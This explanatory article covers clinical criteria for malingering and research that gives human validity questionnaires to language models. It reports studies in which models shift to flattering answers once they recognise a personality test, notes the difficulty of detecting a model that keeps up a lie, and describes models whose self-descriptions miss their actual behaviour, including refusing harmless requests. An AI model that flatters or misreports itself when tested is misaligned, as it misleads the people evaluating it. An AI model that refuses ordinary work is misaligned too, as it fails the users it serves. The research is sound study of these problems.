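In a letter to her therapist, the psychologist could also suggest asking which symptom troubles her most and whether she feared that nobody would take her seriously. In a report for the court, the psychologist would need stronger evidence to use stronger wording. If she said that she could not leave the house, and dated video showed her working shifts at another shop that week, the psychologist could write that her account was false and that she must have known it.

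## Diagnostic criteria for malingering

To call someone who failed a validity test a malingerer, a psychologist has to conclude that the person distorted their responses on purpose and for external gain. The DSM and two sets of criteria, published by the same three neuropsychologists in 1999 and 2020, offer guidance on how to reach that conclusion.

### The DSM's four grounds for suspicion

The DSM-5 defines malingering as intentionally producing false or grossly exaggerated physical or psychological symptoms because of an external incentive. It tells clinicians to suspect malingering strongly if they notice any combination of four things:

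- a legal context, such as a referral from a lawyer
- a marked discrepancy between the claimed distress or disability and the objective findings
- poor cooperation with the assessment or treatment
- antisocial personality disorder.

These are grounds for suspicion, but the DSM gives no method for confirming malingering. According to Psychiatric Times, a clinician still has to establish every part of the definition.

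Each of the four grounds also fits many honest people. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Malingering*, most experts think forensic psychologists should always consider malingering because everyone they examine is in a legal context. That is a sensible reminder, but a legal context can't distinguish feigners from honest examinees because all of them share it. Discrepancies between complaints and findings are typical of functional disorders. People may cooperate poorly because they are severely depressed or resent an examination that the other side's lawyer arranged. Svete and colleagues consider the grounds largely unhelpful and warn of confirmation bias, since a clinician who already suspects someone can easily find a discrepancy or a lack of cooperation.

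In the study in which all the malingerers had antisocial personality disorder, 55% of the other patients had it too, which gives a rough idea of how many people the grounds misclassify. If a court had such patients examined, every one with the disorder would meet two grounds, so a rule that required two would have a specificity of 45% at best, compared with about 65% for the SIMS. At a base rate of 15%, only 24% of the people the two-ground rule flagged would be malingering.

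That study is also the most favourable one for the DSM. Van Impelen and colleagues cite a search that found seven studies of the link between antisocial or psychopathic traits and over-reporting. Four found a fairly weak association, one found none and two had conflicting results. Van Impelen and colleagues found no link in their own hospital sample.

### The 1999 criteria

In 1999 Daniel Slick, Elisabeth Sherman and Grant Iverson published *Diagnostic Criteria for Malingered Neurocognitive Dysfunction*, because they thought psychologists were still diagnosing malingering in largely idiosyncratic ways. Their criteria cover feigned cognitive problems, such as memory loss, and have four parts:

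- Criterion A is a substantial external incentive.
- Criterion B is evidence from ability tests. It can be a score below chance, a failed PVT, or ability scores that conflict with what is known about the brain, with the person's observed behaviour, with other people's reports or with records.
- Criterion C is evidence from self-report. It can be an account that conflicts with any of the same four things, or signs of exaggeration on a questionnaire.
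- Criterion D is that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully accounts for the evidence.

The psychologist then assigns one of three levels. All of them require an incentive.

| Level | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Definite | A score significantly below chance on a forced-choice test, with no other full explanation |
| Probable | Two kinds of evidence from ability tests, or one kind from ability tests and one from self-report, with no other full explanation |
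| Possible | Evidence from self-report only, or evidence for a higher level that another condition might explain |

Researchers soon used these levels to sort examinees when validating new tests, which is one source of the circularity that Leonhard criticised. Some also simplified the rules. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, a systematic review, describes a version for pain patients that required only an incentive, a failed TOMM and a high FBS score, with no search for other explanations.

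### What changed in 2020

*Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (Sherman, Slick and Iverson, 2020) replaced the three levels of possible, probable and definite malingering with a single yes-or-no decision. Under the old rules, a psychologist had to weigh 11 kinds of evidence to choose a level. "Possible" meant little more than that the person might or might not be malingering, and researchers usually left such people out of their comparisons. Only a small minority of cases were "definite", and some studies found no clinical difference between these and "probable" cases.

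Sherman and colleagues had expected many malingerers to score below chance, but most did not, so such a score no longer has its own diagnostic level. They still accept that it shows deliberate deception, though people with factitious disorder also deceive deliberately. One score significantly below chance now meets the new Criterion B, an invalid presentation, but a diagnosis of malingering also requires the other criteria.

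The criteria are less clear about how low a score must be to count as below chance. The 1999 criteria used a confidence interval of at least 90% around chance, which on a 50-item test means a score of 18 or less. The 2020 criteria do not set a probability, but the paper cites a proposal to use a one-tailed level of 0.20. At that level, a score of 21 would count as below chance, although about one in six people who guessed on every item would score 21 or less.

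When a psychologist has given several PVTs, one ordinary failure is no longer enough. The new criteria require at least two, on tests that do not duplicate each other and have false-positive rates of about 10%. The psychologist also has to consider the proportion of tests failed. Sherman and colleagues would accept two failures out of seven or four out of fourteen, but probably not two out of fourteen.

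The proportion of tests failed is an unreliable guide. If the tests are independent and each wrongly fails 10% of honest people, about 15% of those people will fail at least two of seven tests, but only 4% will fail at least four of fourteen, even though the proportion is the same. Sherman and colleagues also offer a better alternative, which is to choose the required number of failures so that the whole set of tests has a low false-positive rate.

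The rules for self-report became looser. Under the 1999 criteria, evidence from questionnaires could support a finding of malingering but could not establish it alone. Now a single failed SVT can meet Criterion B, and the criteria cover feigned physical and psychiatric symptoms as well as cognitive ones. Sherman and colleagues argue that a questionnaire covers a person's usual behaviour and so draws on a larger sample than one memory test does. They concede that others could dispute this, and the argument is weak because someone who exaggerates on one questionnaire has still distorted their answers on only one occasion.

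Criterion B also allows a finding without any failed test if the examiner sees a "compelling inconsistency". For example, a man who had a minor concussion might stutter throughout the interview and then chat fluently with the receptionist.

The new Criterion C requires at least one marked discrepancy between the person's scores or complaints and other evidence, which can be the normal course of the illness, records, or a report from someone with little stake in the result. Under the old rules, a psychologist could diagnose malingering without one. This is the most valuable change, but it protects honest people less than it seems to. One of the paper's examples of a marked discrepancy is severely impaired memory scores after a mild concussion. If a patient does badly on every test because of exhaustion, that exhaustion causes both the failed performance validity tests and the discrepancy.

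The exclusions are now more specific. Moderate to severe dementia, an IQ below about 60, and illness so severe that a person can't manage basic daily activities rule out a finding of malingering. Psychosis ruled it out in 1999 but no longer does, because psychotic people can also malinger and defendants sometimes feign psychosis. Functional disorders do not rule it out either.

### One claimant under both sets of rules

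Suppose a warehouse worker hits his head on a shelf. The hospital records a mild concussion with no loss of consciousness. A year later he is suing his employer and says he can't remember conversations or follow instructions. He takes seven PVTs and fails one, with a score of 38 out of 50 on the TOMM. He passes the SVTs, but his scores on ordinary memory tests are in the severely impaired range.

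Under the 1999 rules, the lawsuit meets Criterion A. The failed TOMM is one kind of evidence under Criterion B, and memory scores far too low for a mild concussion are another. If the psychologist finds no illness that explains these results, the case meets Criterion D and the man is classified as a probable malingerer.

Under the 2020 rules, the lawsuit again meets Criterion A, and the memory scores count as a marked discrepancy under Criterion C. But one failure out of seven does not meet Criterion B, and the psychologist has seen no compelling inconsistency, so the rules do not support a finding of malingering. The psychologist can still report that the concussion is not a credible explanation for his memory scores.

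Small changes to the case lead to different results:

| Change to the case | 1999 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probable | No finding |
| He fails a second PVT | Probable | Malingering |
| His TOMM score is 14, not 38 | Definite | Malingering |
| He passes every PVT and has normal memory scores, but fails the RBS, and his supervisor reports that he remembers instructions well | Possible | Malingering |

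In the last row, the revision raises the weakest of the old levels to a full finding on the basis of one questionnaire scale and one informant. A psychologist should be particularly careful, because real distress can raise the RBS score and a supervisor may side with the company the examinee is suing. Sherman and colleagues ask for an informant with minimal stake in the outcome, so the psychologist should look for someone else.

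The 1999 and 2020 criteria can also disagree about a score below chance. Suppose his injury had been serious, and his records and a neutral colleague confirmed that his memory was poor. With a TOMM score of 14, he could still meet the 1999 criteria for definite malingering. He would not meet the 2020 criteria without a marked discrepancy, even though he almost certainly chose wrong answers on purpose.

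### What an incentive adds

All three definitions require an external incentive, and people fail validity tests more often when they have one. Sherman and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of medical patients without incentives feign or exaggerate cognitive problems, compared with up to 40% of people in injury and disability cases and up to 60% of applicants for social security. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because the "up to" figures are the highest estimates for their settings. Sherman and colleagues also cite studies of fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue and functional neurological disorders in which few patients failed PVTs unless they had something substantial to gain, such as disability benefits.

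They conclude that the incentive, rather than the disorder, causes the failures. But people who receive or seek benefits are probably more disabled than other patients with the same diagnosis, so severity could explain part of the difference. The study of injured workers in Louisiana is stronger evidence, because higher payments were linked to high FBS scores regardless of injury severity.

Even so, at Larrabee's base rate of 40%, most claimants with an incentive to feign do not.

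A likelihood ratio can express how much knowing about an incentive changes the odds of distortion. If 10% of patients in an ordinary clinic distort and 40% of litigants do, the odds rise by a factor of 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. A lawsuit is then about as informative as one failed test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. With Young's estimate of 15% for claimants, the factor is only 1.6. A psychologist who starts from a base rate for litigants has already accounted for the lawsuit, and would count it twice by treating it as further evidence against the claimant.

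Incentives can also be hidden. Criterion A requires an incentive that is clearly identifiable at the time of the examination, but a patient may not mention that she plans to apply for benefits, and a teenager may not say that he is faking concussion symptoms to escape bullies at school. If the psychologist doesn't find out about these incentives, neither person meets the criteria for malingering, although someone with the same scores and a known incentive might.

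Sherman and colleagues widened the list of incentives to catch such cases. It now includes avoiding school, work and duties at home, and they acknowledge that being ill almost always brings some external benefit. If avoiding housework counts as an incentive, nearly every patient meets Criterion A, and a finding of malingering depends almost entirely on the other three criteria.

### Inferring intent by elimination

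Psychologists infer intent when a person has an incentive, produces invalid results and has no condition that explains them, because none of the criteria measures intent directly. *Clinical and Conceptual Problems in the Attribution of Malingering in Forensic Evaluations* (2009) objects that tests may detect feigning but cannot establish the incentive behind it or whether the person acted consciously. In 2011, Rogers, Bender and a colleague suggested that the 1999 criteria might be biased towards classifying too many people as malingerers.

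The neuropsychologist Kyle Boone had raised more specific objections in 2007, which Rogers summarises in his training course. She argued that nobody can apply the requirement that another condition "fully account" for the results. A psychologist may be able to say that depression lowers memory scores, but not that it fully explains a score of 38. The 2020 criteria kept this wording, though the list of excluded conditions makes it easier to apply.

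Boone also questioned whether a score below chance proves conscious intent. Psychologists first used forced-choice tests to study conversion disorder, a functional disorder, and two early researchers held that very low scores showed motivated but not conscious wrong answers. She mentioned a patient with dementia who was not involved in a legal case and scored 0 out of 50 on the TOMM. Guessing would almost never produce that score, so the patient may have misunderstood the task. This patient would not meet the criteria for malingering, but the case shows that interpreting even the strongest test result requires information from outside the test.

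Sherman and colleagues answer the objection about elimination by citing Larrabee, who writes that no single result establishes intent, but the "combined improbability of findings" does when there is an incentive and no viable alternative explanation. They add that clinicians should not attribute failures to a cry for help without independent evidence. They also quote Merckelbach and a colleague, who held in a 2013 paper that malingering is the primary conclusion when someone with an identifiable incentive fails a validity test.

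Larrabee's argument counts against the explanation that the person answered honestly and tried their best, because each further failure on a test that honest patients usually pass makes that explanation less likely. It does not count against factitious disorder, because further failures do not help distinguish that from malingering. If a woman who feigns memory loss because she wants to be a patient also happens to have a lawsuit, diagnosis by elimination will probably label her a malingerer.

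It is one-sided to demand independent evidence for an innocent explanation while accepting intent by default. To separate the motives, clinicians need evidence that the symptoms follow the incentive. Sherman and colleagues describe people with moderate to severe brain injuries who passed validity tests early in a lawsuit and began to fail them as it continued. They also mention people whose symptoms got worse after they met a lawyer, or who were impaired only at work. Illness can produce some of these patterns too, since a job may demand more memory than a hobby does, but they provide evidence about motive that another failed test cannot.

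## Language models that take human questionnaires

Deciding whether someone is over-reporting means comparing their account with their actual condition. Researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, which are programs trained to predict text. A model can mark every item "true" or "false", but it is unclear what condition its answers could match or distort.

### GPT-3.5 and the MMPI-2

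*Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) describes an early attempt to give the MMPI-2 to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that people used through ChatGPT. The attempt is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's models tended to reply that they were AI and had no feelings, so Speed first asked GPT-3.5 to pretend that it was not an AI. She then typed in the statements by hand, which took more than three and a half hours. At item 489, about drugs and alcohol, the model refused to go on pretending. She skipped that item and finished the test in a new conversation.

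Speed read the validity scales much as a psychologist would read a person's:

| Scale | T score | Speed's reading |
|---|---|---|
| VRIN | 61 | Normal |
| TRIN | 120 | Too many "true" answers |
| F | 98 | Severe mental illness or an invalid test |
| Fp | 77 | Raw score of 5, within the limit of 6 |
| L | 35 | Lowest possible, linked to education and a relaxed mind |
| K | 30 | Lowest possible, a hint of mental illness or of many "true" answers |

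Speed states that a TRIN score above 80 invalidates a profile, but she interpreted GPT-3.5's clinical scales anyway because VRIN and other scores suggested that the answers were not random. The clinical scores included T = 96 on Schizophrenia and T = 85 on Hypomania. She concluded that GPT-3.5 showed "significant psychopathology" if the profile was valid.

She was right that the answers depended on content to some degree. GPT-3.5 marked 77% of the statements "true" and gave five of the 27 rare answers on Fp. Someone who marked the same share "true" without reading the statements would give between 6 and 21 of them, depending on how many of the rare answers are "true".

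VRIN can miss yes-saying. Marking 77% of items "true" regardless of content would give a raw TRIN score of about 17, compared with about 10 for answering by coin toss. It would also lower L and K, which count mostly "false" answers, so those low scores are weak evidence about education or illness.

Speed's interpretation also assumed that one respondent with a lasting condition gave all the answers. But GPT-3.5 had been told to play a human, and the second conversation started with no record of the first. It scored high on impression management on the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, yet got the lowest possible scores on the MMPI-2 scales for implausible virtue. If a person had a high F score, a psychologist would ask whether it came from illness, carelessness or feigning, but none of these obviously describes a program answering for an invented man.

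Speed concluded that GPT-3.5 was unlikely to be sentient and that its scores on several questionnaires varied more than a person's should, though she was less cautious about the profile.

### Assigned roles in MindShift

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 short character sketches rather than asking it to describe itself. One sketch described a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. The researchers then added descriptions of psychological tendencies, one at a time, for 15 MMPI-2 scales that measure problems such as anxiety, depression and cynicism.

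Each tendency came in three versions. For depression, the first described someone who is always in a good mood, the second someone with mild depression, and the third someone with severe depression, constant guilt and suicidal thoughts. This gave 4,500 combinations for each model. The researchers presented each statement separately so that no answer could influence the next, and the model completed a sentence with "true" or "false".

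The tested models came from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Phi, Qwen and DeepSeek families, among others. The norms came from 41 language models, because models' average scores differ greatly from people's. A T score of 50 is therefore average for a language model playing these roles. People rarely endorse the items on the infrequency (F) scale, but a high F score on these norms means only that a model endorses more of them than other models do.

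Vasiliuk and colleagues also used the consistency scales. They excluded one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it answered "true" 96% of the time. For the other models, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are. Most values were around 0.8, similar to those for people, but the scales were unreliable in models with a VRIN score above 80.

The researchers take this as evidence that VRIN detects invalid results from models. The evidence is weak because alpha also falls when a model gives unrelated answers to related items, so a model that answers erratically will do badly on both measures.

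The TRIN check looks more useful, but it may have caught too few models. Falcon-7B Instruct still appears in the results tables, and its scores show how yes-saying looks on these norms. It averaged 57 to 64 on 13 of the 15 problem scales but only 38 on L and 36 on K. The version of Qwen2.5-72B without extra training to follow instructions has almost the same profile, differing from Falcon's by no more than five points on any of the 15 scales or on F, L and K. It may also have answered "true" to most items, though average scores alone cannot prove it.

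### Whether role-playing validates the test

Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is a valid measure of personality traits in language models. Their main evidence is that adding a tendency moved the matching score in the expected direction. In large instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3, this happened in 98% to 100% of cases for the strongest descriptions and 95% to 97% for the opposite ones. ("Instruction-tuned" means that developers trained the model further to follow requests.)

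These results show that the models can follow a role. The strong depression description mentions tears, guilt and pessimism, and depression scales have items about the same things. A model that can match the description to the items will mark those items "true". Students told to feign depression also score high on these scales, but psychologists would not conclude that they are depressed.

The high alpha values have the same weakness. If a model plays some characters who are severely depressed and others who are always cheerful, its answers to the depression items will rise and fall together across the characters. The scale will look reliable even if the model has no level of depression of its own.

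*MindShift* is therefore better evidence about role-playing than about personality, which makes it useful to someone who wants a model to play a character consistently. To support the claim about traits, the researchers would need to show that a model has a stable profile without being assigned one, and that the profile does not depend on how the items are worded.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

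*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested models without assigned characters. The method uses forward items, where agreement indicates more of a trait, and reversed items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one.

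They describe each answer with an equation:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. It is positive for acquiescence and negative for no-saying.

If F is a respondent's average answer to forward items and R is the average answer to reversed items, the noise largely cancels out and

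F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a five-point scale, m is 3. Two respondents who both average 4 on the forward items can then be very different:

| Forward average | Reversed average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3 | (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 + (4 − 2) / 2 = 4 | (4 + 2) / 2 − 3 = 0 |

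The first respondent agrees with everything and is at the midpoint on the trait. The second worries more and is less calm, so the answers are consistent. Both would score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

The same reasoning works for a group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reversed averages, so the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will rise together and correlate positively. With a correlation of r, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r) / 2.

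### Results from 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item questionnaire on five broad personality traits and compared them with 20,993 people who had already taken it. Forty-six were open models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini model and Grok 4.2. Each model received each item in a new conversation.

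The table shows the correlations between forward and reversed averages.

| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for 84% of the differences between models ((1 + 0.68) / 2) and 9% of the differences between people ((1 − 0.82) / 2). Across the five traits, it accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people.

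Five open models each gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, so they do not explain the result. Misunderstood negations do not explain it either, because dropping the reversed items that contain a negation hardly changes the correlations.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not mean that 84% of any one model's score is bias. If training made every model equally calm, bias would account for all the remaining differences between their scores, even if the bias were small. The percentages are so high partly because the models did cluster near the midpoint on the traits.

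The bias was smaller in the commercial models. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relation between model size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

Meyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the most capable models fall outside the human range. They base this on a comparison with people's average answers across the whole sample. They argue that averaging removes noise, but it also cancels out the opposite biases of people who tend to say yes and people who tend to say no, so the average looks less biased than most individuals. The evidence for a strong bias is therefore good for open models but much less clear for commercial ones. Because the researchers tested only ten commercial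 models, they treat those results as descriptive.

Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end. The cause is unknown. Training a model to please users might be expected to produce yes-saying, which would not explain the models that leaned low. Each model's lean was fairly stable within one type of questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

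### How bias can look like reliability

Meyer and colleagues show that bias alone can produce a high alpha, which psychologists normally take as evidence that a scale's items measure the same thing.

Suppose ten models have identical traits and differ only in how much they lean towards "agree". On a scale of ten forward items, a model that leans strongly will score high on every item, and one that leans the other way will score low on every item. If the average correlation between items is 0.61, then

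alpha = 10 × 0.61 / (1 + 9 × 0.61) = 0.94

The reliability looks excellent, although the scores reflect no difference in the trait. If five of the ten items are reversed, then after the usual rescoring the bias raises scores on the forward items and lowers them on the reversed ones. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 still correlate at +0.61, but the other 25 correlate at −0.61. The average correlation is about −0.07, and the apparent reliability disappears.

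Meyer and colleagues found much the same pattern in 29 real instruments, the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlations fell to about zero. The correlation between the proportion of reversed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

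The researchers repeated the analysis on the open models under ten conditions, varying the order of the answer options and whether the model could see earlier items, among other things. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95.

Some of the 24 risk measures were choices between gambles, which are open to response bias just as self-descriptions are. A model can tend to pick whichever gamble is labelled "B", just as it can tend to pick "agree". If B is always the risky option, this tendency looks like risk-seeking. The models' bias was about 1.7 times as large on the risk measures as on the personality scales.

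Meyer and colleagues ran each model at its most predictable setting and treated it as a single respondent in its default state. Their results therefore do not rule out stable traits in models. The items may suit models badly, since many apply only to someone with a body or a social life. The study shows that high reliability on a questionnaire of forward items is not evidence of a trait.

### Socially desirable answers

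Balanced items do not protect against flattering answers. If a model gives a 5 to "I respect others" and a 1 to "I get back at others", the equations estimate its agreeableness as 5 and its bias as zero. A model that describes itself as good regardless of how it behaves would get the same result.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for such answers in eight models that newer ones have since replaced. They used a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items a model saw at once. GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it saw 20 items than when it saw one:

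| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All eight models shifted in the same direction. The average shift between one item and ten was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. It was smaller for OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, PaLM 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2.

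Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise that someone is testing their personality. After five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey skewed its answers about as much as showing it five items did, even when it saw only one item at a time.

The second experiment is the better evidence because it changes the information given to the model without changing the number of items. But neither experiment shows that the answers to single items were more accurate. Most of the single-item scores were close to 3, the midpoint, so GPT-4 may have been giving noncommittal answers until the prompt contained enough context for it to adopt a persona.

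Yes-saying explains part of the shift but probably not most of it. When Salecha and colleagues rewrote every item in the forward direction, GPT-4's scores moved by 0.76 points, and when they reversed every item, the scores moved by 0.37. A pure yes-sayer's scores would have moved in opposite directions on the two versions. In the trait-and-bias model, averaging the two shifts removes this bias and leaves about 0.57 points, or three quarters of the shift on the forward version. This assumes that GPT-4 understood the negations in the reversed items.

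### Choosing between equally flattering statements

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried to make it harder for language models to give flattering answers. They tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each of about 100 personality statements was, on a scale from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.
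2. The researchers chose 60 statements and arranged them in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable. "Get chores done right away" went with "Make friends easily", for example, because both scored 8.07. The largest gap in any pair was 0.18.
3. Each model played 50 characters with known personality profiles. It rated the 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale and also said which statement in each pair fitted the character better, and by how much. It did both tasks twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make a really good impression.

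The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the trait levels most likely to have produced the language model's whole set of choices. Counting how often it chose statements about each trait would not work, because a higher count on one trait forces a lower count on another.

With single ratings, the instruction to make a good impression shifted scores in the desirable direction for every model and trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 were significant. The other 41 may not be zero, because with 50 characters a shift must be roughly half a standard deviation to reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Okada and colleagues also found that some models still shifted by more than a negligible amount.

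Scores from single ratings often matched the characters' assigned profiles more closely than scores from pairs did, though most of the scores from pairs still correlated with those profiles at 0.50 or more. The comparison somewhat favors single ratings, because each model gave 60 of them but made only 30 choices between paired statements.

Assigned roles are a better standard here than in *MindShift*. Okada and colleagues ask whether a questionnaire can recover a known profile when the model has been told to distort it. An assigned profile suits that purpose because they do not claim to measure the models' own personalities.

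As in any simulation design, the models distorted their answers because the researchers told them to. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave flattering answers without that instruction, but Okada and colleagues did not test whether matched pairs reduce this distortion too.

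## Which designs work for questioning AI models

Psychologists' validity tests depend on assumptions about the person answering, such as that they belong to a population with known habits or that they do not know what an item is for. Only some of these assumptions hold for a language model, so researchers have to judge each design separately.

### Paired items

Paired items require the fewest assumptions. The researcher needs only two statements with comparable content, not a reference group or a theory of why a respondent would distort their answers. Meyer and colleagues could therefore use forward and reversed items to measure acquiescence in models.

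A person who contradicts himself within an hour has often misread something or stopped reading, but a model may contradict itself because the two questions came with different instructions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instruction really changed what the model believed, in the sense that the belief predicts its behaviour. If a researcher paired "I am Gemini" from one conversation with "I am Qwen" from another, the answers would contradict each other without either being a lie. Both items of a pair should therefore come with the same instructions.

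Consistent answers are weak evidence of honesty in AI models, as in people. Smith and colleagues consider asking a model the same question in different wordings a good way to find out what it believes, unless it is keeping up a lie. A model that lies consistently will pass this test, as will a claimant who invents insomnia and sticks to his story.

### Consistent answers that do not match behaviour

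In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether consistent self-descriptions are also accurate. Earlier researchers had used questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour could have come from unsuitable items. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

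Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The 240 ordinary rating items formed five groups, with answers rising and falling together within each group, and Contreras treated these groups as traits. The trait scores looked excellent by the usual standards, since Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 and the two halves of the data produced nearly the same five groups.

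To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from each of 25 models. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the ratings correlated across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
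| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately, so the replies differed in ways that raters could see. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect self-report would have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78. The actual correlation was far lower, at 0.09. Guardedness is the clearest case because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

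The results for single traits are less certain. With 25 models, the confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true relation could be strong or absent. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the models had no common standard for rating themselves. The items did not ask them to compare themselves with one another, so a model that gives itself 4 out of 5 for caution could be right by its own standard and still rank in the wrong place. But this can't easily explain another of Contreras's results. The models' rankings on the other 60 items, which described a situation and offered four responses, were unrelated to their rankings on the rating items for the same subjects (an average correlation of −0.07).

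High reliability therefore means that a model gives much the same description each time, whether or not the description is true. Checking the description against another model's ratings may not help. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. That difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for other tests), but a researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

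### Rare answers, virtues and symptoms

An infrequency scale needs a large reference group whose members mostly answer honestly. Twenty models from seven families amount to far fewer than 20 independent respondents, because models in a family share training data and methods. If none of seven independent respondents endorses an item, the true endorsement rate could still be as high as 35%, which is too high for an infrequency scale.

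The bigger problem is that an infrequency scale can flag honest answers. If training has taught nearly all models to deny a tendency they really have, denial is the common answer, and the scale would flag the one model that admits the tendency.

Virtue items fail with AI models because a model's denial of a common failing may be correct. A person who denies ever putting off a letter or enjoying a rival's failure looks suspicious, but a model has no letters or rivals. A virtue scale for models would need failings that all models have and that a researcher can confirm, such as "I sometimes give a wrong answer with complete confidence" (an invented item).

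Items about implausible symptoms work only if feigners don't know which symptoms are rare. A model may have learned this from its training text, which can include articles about the scales and sometimes, as with the FBS, the published items. A model that had learned what these items are for could deny the rare symptoms and claim only common ones. There is also no group of models with confirmed complaints to serve as a comparison group, as genuine patients do for people, so nobody knows which complaints would be implausible for a model.

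### Checking confidence against an answer key

A researcher can avoid several of these problems by asking a model about something with a known answer. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) used data from 20 models that had answered 524 test questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli then redefined several MMPI scales in terms of these choices.

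| Index | What the MMPI scale measures | What Cacioli's index measures |
|---|---|---|
| L | Claims of unusual virtue | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps |
| Fp | Symptoms that are rare among patients | Share of right answers that the model withdraws |
| RBS | Complaints typical of people who fail PVTs | Share of right answers withdrawn, minus share of wrong answers withdrawn |

The third index follows from the other two:

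RBS = Fp − (1 − L)

If a model withdraws 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its RBS is −0.30, and its withdrawals are informative. An RBS near zero means that withdrawals are unrelated to correctness, and a positive RBS means that the model withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. Cacioli classed a model as invalid if L reached 0.95, Fp reached 0.50 or RBS was above zero. He argues that the borrowing is purely statistical and doesn't require claiming that models have personalities or feel doubt.

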